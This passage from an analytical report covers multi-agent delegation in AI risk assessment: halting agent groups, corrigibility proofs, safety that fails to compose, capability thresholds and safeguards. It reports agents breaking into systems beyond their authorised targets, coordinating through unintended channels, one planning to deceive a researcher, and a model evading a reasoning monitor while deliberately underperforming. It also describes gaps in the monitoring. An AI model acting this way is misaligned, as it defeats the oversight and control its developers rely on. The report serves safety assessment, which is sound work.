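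In August 2026, OpenAI was developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or evaluation. Its plan lists these tools under "Changes made", but the text shows they were unfinished. OpenAI was also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when staff don't answer an alert.

A new rule for staff was further along. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This addresses the mistake of 27 June, when responders let the run continue. But because the target for notification is also 30 minutes, a group of agents could still run for about an hour after the monitor detects a problem.

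Halting agents by type would end unrelated runs of the same evaluation, and it could miss a subagent of another type or a program that the agents had started on someone else's machine. To stop exactly the descendants of one orchestrator, the software needs the records described earlier of which agent launched which. A company can test its stop with little effort by launching a harmless group of agents three layers deep, ending the orchestrator, and counting how many agents are still running a minute later and how many credentials still work.

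All of these tools end an agent whether or not it cooperates. A separate line of theoretical research studies how to build agents that accept being stopped or corrected, a property called corrigibility, and that pass this property on to the agents they launch. One of Nayebi's (2026) requirements for such an agent is that any subagents it creates must also respect shutdown commands. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that under certain assumptions the probability of a safety violation stays below a fixed bound, even for agents that launch others. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever commit a safety violation, although a procedure can check this over a limited period.

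*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead proposes changing an agent's goal so that it loses nothing by creating only agents that accept correction and that, in turn, create only such agents. The analysis assumes that the designer already knows which actions would create an agent that resists correction, which would be hard to know with language models that write their own briefings. These results describe what a well-built agent could guarantee, but current models can't be assumed to meet their conditions.

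### Can a group of safe agents be unsafe?

In several of these gaps, checking each agent doesn't amount to checking the group. Anderson makes the general claim that safety often doesn't compose. A group may lack a safety property that all its members have, such as accepting shutdown, or may have a dangerous ability that none of them has.

The simplest argument for this is that some abilities are dangerous only in combination. Suppose one agent can read the booking program's customer records but can't send anything outside the company, and another can send messages outside but can't read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a formal proof of this kind using only three capabilities. It also shows that a map of the system that links capabilities only in pairs can't represent the danger, because the forbidden result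 requires two capabilities at once. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* reaches a related conclusion about lists of approved agents. If each agent is approved because it is safe with some partners, the list would also allow unsafe pairings.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, apply the idea to AI systems accepting shutdown. In their example, two countries each have an AI system that can act on a cyber threat immediately, wait for human approval or shut itself off. The table shows what one system gains from each choice, depending on what the other does.

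| This system's choice | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without approval | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait for approval | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Shut itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the other system is off, waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 4, so a system tested alone will wait. If it expects the other system to act, acting is worth 3 and waiting only 2, so it acts. The other system reasons the same way, so both acting is a stable outcome, even though each would get 6 if both waited. Both waiting is also stable, so the group won't necessarily fail, but evaluators can't tell which outcome will occur by testing each system alone.

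Their model of a single agent also has an implication for orchestrators. The agent believes that an action's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and it expects the person overseeing it to make some mistakes, more of them as $\beta$ grows. It waits for approval only when

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the limit is 2, so the agent waits. If reports from subagents reduce $\sigma$ to 1, the limit falls to 0.5 and the agent acts without asking. But the reports might all come from copies of one model that made the same mistake, and the agent would then be more confident without being better informed. Agrawal and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and their game doesn't test language models.

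Formal results like these show that checking every agent individually is not always enough. They don't measure how often groups fail in practice, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* describes its own counterexample as intentionally minimal. The experiments and incidents are better evidence of what happens in practice, but they are harder to interpret. Anderson cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved more unethically than the same model did alone. In Irregular's simulated company, an analyst agent reported that it lacked access and stopped, but broke in after the lead agent's demands.

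The Hugging Face attack may show a group amplifying bad behaviour more than creating it, because the agents that joined may not have been safe individually. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. He also thinks the group made individual failings worse, and some agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue.

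OpenAI's report on the incident says that communication between agents can create risk but isn't inherently a problem, and that an official collaboration tool lets models divide work and finish sooner. It attributes the trouble in July to agents on unrelated tasks using channels that nobody had intended. OpenAI plans to train agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels. It also plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents or runs as a reason to escalate an incident.

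This is compatible with the claim that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. That claim supports testing agents as a group, not forbidding them to communicate. An official channel helps oversight because the company can record its messages, check who sent them and shut it down. But messages sent through an official channel can still be unsafe. Irregular's lead agent pressured its subagent through the channel that the designers had provided. Official and unofficial communication may also be hard to separate if training on the official tool taught the agents to seek each other out.

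Communication between agents can also prevent harm. In July, one agent dropped a plan to deceive a researcher after another agent objected, and Irregular's reviewing agent usually refused to publish the password. Whether communication does more good than harm probably depends on the model, the task and the instructions. An evaluator could measure this by running the same tasks with the collaboration tool on and off and counting the unauthorised actions in each case.

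## Writing delegation into a risk assessment

A risk assessment has to end in a decision about safeguards. Delegation makes this decision harder because the same model can fall on either side of a capability threshold depending on how many agents it may launch and how much they may spend. An assessor has to settle five things in order, since each depends on the ones before it: who might cause the harm and on what budget, which test result to compare with the threshold, how much to add to that result for better scaffolds, which safeguards to assume, and what would require reopening the assessment. For example, an assessor can't judge whether a test with 64 subagents is realistic without a particular attacker in mind.

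### Two risks that need separate answers

Delegation changes two risks in different ways. A person may use agents to attack someone, or the agents may do something that nobody authorised. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's capability thresholds, separates safeguards against a malicious user from safeguards against a misaligned model, one that causes harm by itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has separate risk tiers for cyber offence and loss of control.

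| Question | Misuse by people | Unauthorised action by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the budget? | The attacker | The developer or customer running the agents |
| What can delegation change? | The number of targets, the speed of an attack, or how well protected a target it can reach | The number of agents that might go wrong, and how far one agent's bad idea spreads |
| What should the evaluator test? | Success with the best arrangement the attacker could assemble | How often agents exceed their task, given the tools and contact with other agents they will have in use |
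| What reduces the risk? | Refusals, checks on users, monitoring for misuse | Narrow permissions, isolation, monitoring, a stop that reaches every agent |

Single-agent tests can be especially misleading about unauthorised action. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published account of the model's abilities and safety, adds that the cheaper GPT-6 Sol made no attempt to attack an off-limits system in a test of this kind.

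GPT-6 Sol did worse when it came across messages from other agents. In another of OpenAI's tests, models could find a message board apparently used by their peers. GPT-6 Sol tried to communicate in 26% of the runs in which it found the board, and carried out the unauthorised action the test was designed to detect in 11%. GPT-6 Astra tried to communicate in 27% but took no such action. The tests involve different temptations, so the 11% doesn't measure the effect of peers alone. But an assessor who had seen only the first test would have found no misconduct by GPT-6 Sol.

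Launching more agents also gives rare misbehaviour more chances to occur. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Sol's work on 50,319 internal coding tasks, and its monitoring raised 42 of the more serious flags, a rate of 0.083%. If each of 64 subagents independently had a 0.083% chance of raising such a flag, about 5% of runs would contain at least one. But the agents may not be independent. Anderson warns that something in a shared environment could make many copies of a model misbehave together. If all 64 always behaved alike, only 0.083% of runs would go wrong, but all 64 agents would misbehave at once in those runs. Assuming independence may therefore overestimate how often runs go wrong and underestimate how many agents can misbehave at once.

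### The attacker and the budget

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tries to estimate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could get from an AI model. The assessor therefore has to describe an adversary before choosing a test. That description should include the adversary's budget, because one of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger is that the same outcome could not already be achieved with existing tools at that scale, by that kind of attacker or "for that cost".

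In the Astra card, OpenAI says it considered both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations. Its worst cases include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. It doesn't publish a budget for either kind of attacker.

The most useful figure is often the money available per target. An attacker with $M$ dollars and $n$ targets can spend on average

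$$b = \frac{M}{n}$$

on each. The operator of the autumn 2026 campaign against company websites spent an estimated $4 per site on tokens. A test that spends $1,000 on each attempt says little about that operator, though it may describe a state agency that wants to enter one particular ministry. The assessor should also state how long the attacker has before defenders respond, how many failures they can afford, whether they can build a scaffold or only download one, and whether they have an ordinary account, a stolen account with special permissions or a copy of the model itself.

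The wording of the threshold also affects which gain from delegation matters. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity includes removing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. Its Critical level includes developing working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Attacking more targets matters mainly for the High level and doesn't require delegation. The Critical level concerns how difficult the attacks are, so when a model is near that level, assessors have more reason to ask whether subagents would enable it to reach it.

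### What developers test now

For threshold decisions, OpenAI's policy commits it to testing with the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". The policy's chapter on measuring capabilities doesn't mention subagents. But a tool for launching them is part of a scaffold, so on a plain reading the policy calls for testing with subagents wherever they improve the result.

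OpenAI followed this reading in part when it judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. According to the OpenAI card, its experts gave the model a goal, the target's source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to gain higher privileges on a well-protected operating system.

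OpenAI doesn't report a single-agent run on these targets, how many subagents Astra launched, how many tokens they used or how many attempts failed. The result supports a judgement about the whole system, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the subagents mattered. Irregular tested the same model and observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. However, Irregular worked without public internet access and chose its own targets, so subagents are only one possible explanation for the difference from OpenAI's result.

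Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 discusses cyber danger and delegation almost entirely separately. Anthropic doesn't mention subagents when describing its five cyber capability tests. It says it used no custom scaffold to improve scores on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in developing an exploit. AISI tested an early version of the model on its cyber ranges with 100 million tokens per attempt, and doesn't mention subagents in its published findings either.

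Yet the same card has a chapter on groups of agents, covering web research and programming. Anthropic tested teams of peers and an orchestrator that could launch any number of subagents. On a web research test, a ten-agent team scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent, and finished 5.9 times faster than a single agent with 10 million tokens. Each team member was limited to one million tokens. If that limit covers everything an agent used, the team had no more tokens than that single agent, and the comparison is close to fair. When the task was to rebuild programs, a five-agent team reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time a single agent needed. The orchestrator with subagents got the highest final score, but both kinds of group used more tokens than the single agent.

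These results provide little evidence about hacking, and Anthropic calculated the times from token counts instead of measuring them directly. But the results show that Anthropic had working delegation scaffolds that it could have tried on its cyber tests.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to testing models against thresholds for catastrophic risk. Another document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, describes how Anthropic meets the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's AI law. The Opus 5 card's chapter on the Responsible Scaling Policy covers chemical and biological weapons, AI research and alignment. In a separate chapter on cybersecurity, Anthropic ranks Opus 5 above Opus 4.8 and below Mythos 5, and chooses safeguards close to those of Claude Fable 5. Leaving subagents out of the tests won't change this ranking if they help all these models equally.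 But if newer models delegate better, as Anthropic claims for Opus 5, the comparison may understate how much more dangerous the new model is.

On 26 August 2026, Anderson wrote that system cards contained almost no multi-agent tests. The exceptions he named were the basic tests in the Opus 5 card and Vending Bench Arena, a competitive business simulation. He slightly overstated this, because Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a multi-agent score of 86.57% on web research. A week after Anderson's article, the Astra card added the trials with 64 subagents and the message-board test. But none of these tests measures what delegation adds to a model's ability to attack, so his criticism still applies to the main question for a cyber assessor.

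### The dispute over the headline number

The headline number is the result that the assessor compares with the threshold. One view is that it should come from the strongest available arrangement of agents, because attackers will use that arrangement. The Preparedness Framework's wording on scaffolds reflects this view. The other view is that it should come from a simple standard agent, partly so that results stay comparable over time and partly because the next model may improve results more than any scaffold could. AISI takes this approach with its deliberately plain suite of short tasks.

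The claim that attackers will use the strongest arrangement is only partly true. Attackers have built multi-agent systems from free software, so the skill required is not a major obstacle. But an attacker with many easy targets, like the operator of the autumn 2026 campaign, has little reason to spend more on each. The claim is more convincing for a well-funded attacker with one valuable target. Evaluators also have no obvious way to know when they have found the strongest arrangement. A laboratory that spends six months tuning its orchestrator will report a higher score than one that spends a week, even if their models are equally capable.

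A standard test is worth keeping because it lets people compare models. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, quotes two scores for that model on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar environments. The model scored 63% with one set-up and 99% with a new adapter between it and the test. Someone who compared the 99% with an older model's score on the first set-up would credit the new model with 36 points that came from the adapter.

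Scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. On ExploitBench, OpenAI combines the progress from five attempts at each flaw and reports 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic combines three attempts and reports 78% for Mythos 5. On ExploitGym, OpenAI limits tokens but not time, while Anthropic stops runs after two or six hours. A standard agent is useful for comparison only if everyone also standardises the number of attempts, the budget and the scoring. It could also become less fair if newer models learn to delegate in training, because an agent without subagents would then understate their ability more than it did for older models.

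The evidence so far suggests that a new model usually matters more than a new scaffold. On Anthropic's test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 reached an average of 9.62 out of 16 stages, or 10.14 when the scaffold prompted it to keep trying after it stopped early. Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 with the same prompting, so changing the model added nearly nine times as much to the score as changing the scaffold. However, the prompt was a very small change to the scaffold, and an orchestrator might add more.

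Even if the next model brings a bigger jump in capability, that doesn't determine what safeguards the current one needs. The next model will get its own assessment. If subagents already take the current model over a threshold, waiting for the next one before adding safeguards leaves people exposed.

The two sides therefore want results for different purposes. For a threshold decision, the assessor should use the result from the strongest arrangement that evaluators have found within the assumed attacker's budget. The result from a standard single agent is better for tracking progress between models. Publishing both results requires little extra testing, because an evaluator who measures the gain from delegation already tests both arrangements.

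### A margin for better scaffolds

A model's weights may stay the same for a year while the software around it improves. OpenAI therefore treats any capability test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", but its framework gives no figure for how far a model's capability might exceed its test result. A universal figure would be hard to defend because the gains from better software vary widely. A reminder to keep trying raised Opus 5's ExploitBench average by about 5%, while a new adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by more than half.

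An assessor could estimate the margin by retesting an older model with current scaffolds. Suppose it succeeded in 30% of attempts when released and, eight months later, succeeds in 38% with the same total tokens. Better scaffolds have added about 1 percentage point a month. The assessor can then treat a new model as over the threshold $\theta$ if

$$S + r\,t \ge \theta$$

where $S$ is its measured success rate, $r$ the monthly gain from scaffolds and $t$ the number of months until the developer can next strengthen its safeguards. With $S$ at 46%, $r$ at 1 point, $t$ at six months and a threshold of 50%, the model counts as over. Scaffolds can improve in jumps, so the average rate is only a starting point.

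The margin also depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that offers access through its own servers can restrict use if someone publishes a much better orchestrator. If the company releases the weights, it can't take them back, so $t$ has no natural end and a small margin is hard to justify. In either case, the assessor should avoid counting the same improvement twice. A margin added to a single-agent score has to cover both delegation and future scaffolds, but if the score already includes good delegation, the margin only has to cover future scaffolds.

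A low score deserves extra caution if the model could have done badly on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform on a multiple-choice test and avoid detection, evaded a monitor of its reasoning on at least 89% of the affected questions. This shows that the model can hide underperformance when told to, but isn't evidence that it underperformed in its cyber tests. If a model does underperform on purpose, the Preparedness Framework allows the assessor to use a cautious upper estimate instead of the measured score.

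### Which safeguards to assume

The assessor should measure capability with safeguards off and then judge the remaining risk with them on. If refusals lower the capability score and the assessor then counts them again as a safeguard, the model will look safer than it is.

How much a model helps with exploits can depend heavily on the user's access level. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of test requests for proof-of-concept exploits under standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access level for approved defenders. An attacker who steals an approved account is therefore much more dangerous than one with an ordinary account. OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model, and a risk assessment should reach a separate conclusion about them.

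Some safeguards allow the kind of work that is easiest to divide among agents. With Opus 5, Anthropic blocks many offensive tasks but lets every user search source code for flaws, because developers need to fix them. Anthropic's experiment with 45 agents suggests that such searches suit large groups. An attacker could use an ordinary account to have many agents find flaws, then develop the exploits with another model. Anthropic may be right to allow the searches, but the assessor can't assume that this safeguard limits the flaws a group of agents can find.

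The assessor also needs to know whether the monitoring can connect a group's work. OpenAI says it considers harmful projects split across sessions and accounts, and for ordinary users it blocks large-scale vulnerability research by agents. However, developers can send Astra certain requests without a lasting conversation identifier, and OpenAI's monitoring for unauthorised action can't connect these into one history or automatically pause the conversation. A customer's scaffold could launch subagents through such requests. The monitor also runs while the agents work and doesn't approve each step beforehand, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

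The developer should test its safeguards against the same arrangement of agents that produced the main result it reports. A monitor fast enough to stop one agent may be too slow to stop a group that finishes in a fifth of the time.

### What should reopen the assessment

The Preparedness Framework requires a new review when OpenAI releases an agentic system that substantially extends what its models can do, or significantly changes how people can use an existing one. Changes to delegation can easily qualify. A product update might raise the number of subagents, let subagents launch their own, or give them a shared memory, all without changing the model. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", a new product in which always-on agents run on Astra.

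An assessment can also become out of date because of outside events, such as a better public scaffold, a fall in token prices, or an intrusion in which subagents did something the tests had suggested they couldn't. Evidence that supposedly separate test runs had communicated should also prompt a reassessment. It is best to write these triggers down in advance, with numerical thresholds, because a company with a product on sale will be reluctant to decide later that a change was significant.

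Events in August 2026 prompted this kind of reconsideration. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's abilities as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of that kind and began preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links one risk judgement to greater uncertainty after disclosures about models' behaviour in cyber evaluations.

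### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards once a model completes at least 50% of a set of simulated network attacks. Tokens cost $2 per million however the agents use them. The evaluator gets these results:

| Arrangement | Total tokens | Cost per target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50 million | $100 | 30% |
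| Orchestrator with subagents | 50 million | $100 | 28% |
| Ten independent runs | 10 × 50 million | $1,000 | 40% |
| One agent | 500 million | $1,000 | 44% |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 500 million | $1,000 | 56% |

Only the orchestrator with the $1,000 budget passes the threshold. It scores 26 percentage points higher than one agent with $100, with 14 points coming from the extra tokens and 12 from delegation. The assessment therefore depends on who might be willing to spend $1,000 on a target.

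| Who might cause the harm | Budget | Best result within budget | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal with 100 similar targets | $10,000, or $100 each | 30% | Below the threshold |
| A criminal with ten valuable targets | $10,000, or $1,000 each | 56% | Above |
| A state group with one target and one chance before defenders react | $1 million | At least 56% | Above |
| Agents acting without authorisation in a developer's tests | 50 million tokens per run | 30% | Below, unless runs combine their budgets |

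The criminal with 100 targets would expect about 30 break-ins using single agents. Spending $1,000 on each of ten targets would produce only five or six, so this criminal has no reason to use the stronger arrangement. The assessment rates this attacker "below the threshold", even though the expected number of break-ins is the highest we can calculate from the table for this example. A threshold based on success per attempt does not capture this harm, so the assessor should estimate the number of victims separately.

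The last row needs care because the developer, rather than a hacker, has already paid for the tokens. If ten runs find a way to share their work, as agents did in July 2026, they have 500 million tokens between them, and the developer's limit on each run no longer limits the group. They might do worse than the orchestrator because they would be coordinating as peers, but the 30% figure would no longer be safe to rely on.

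The 56% is also uncertain. If it came from 100 independent attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 66%. A cautious assessor would still treat the model as over the threshold for attackers who can spend $1,000 per target, because the best estimate is above it and better scaffolds would raise that estimate. For a model on sale to the public, that means applying the stronger safeguards unless the developer can prevent such attackers from using the model.

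If tokens fall from $2 to $0.20 per million, the criminal with 100 targets can afford to use the orchestrator on each one and would expect 56 break-ins. The assessor could therefore list that price in the assessment as a reason to reopen it.

### What to disclose

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. In the Astra card, OpenAI doesn't name the browser or operating system that the model broke into, because others might exploit the flaws before their makers fix them. Token counts and numbers of agents carry much less risk. An assessment that takes delegation into account should disclose:

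- **The assumed attacker:** their money, number of targets, time, skill and type of access.
- **The arrangement behind the headline number:** the scaffold, any instructions about delegating, the limits on subagents and how many the model actually launched.
- **The comparisons:** results for one agent and for independent runs at the same total token budget, or a statement that nobody ran them.
- **The full cost and sample:** tokens across all agents, money, elapsed time, the number of attempts and any runs left out.
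- **The margin:** its size, the evidence for it and the date by which the developer will review it.
- **The safeguards:** which were on during testing, which the verdict relies on, and whether anyone tested them against a group.
- **Unauthorised action:** a separate verdict, with results from tests in which agents could encounter one another.
- **The evaluators' access:** whether they could read every agent's reasoning and actions. When AISI tested Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long cyber runs.
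- **The triggers:** the prices, product changes and incidents that would reopen the assessment.
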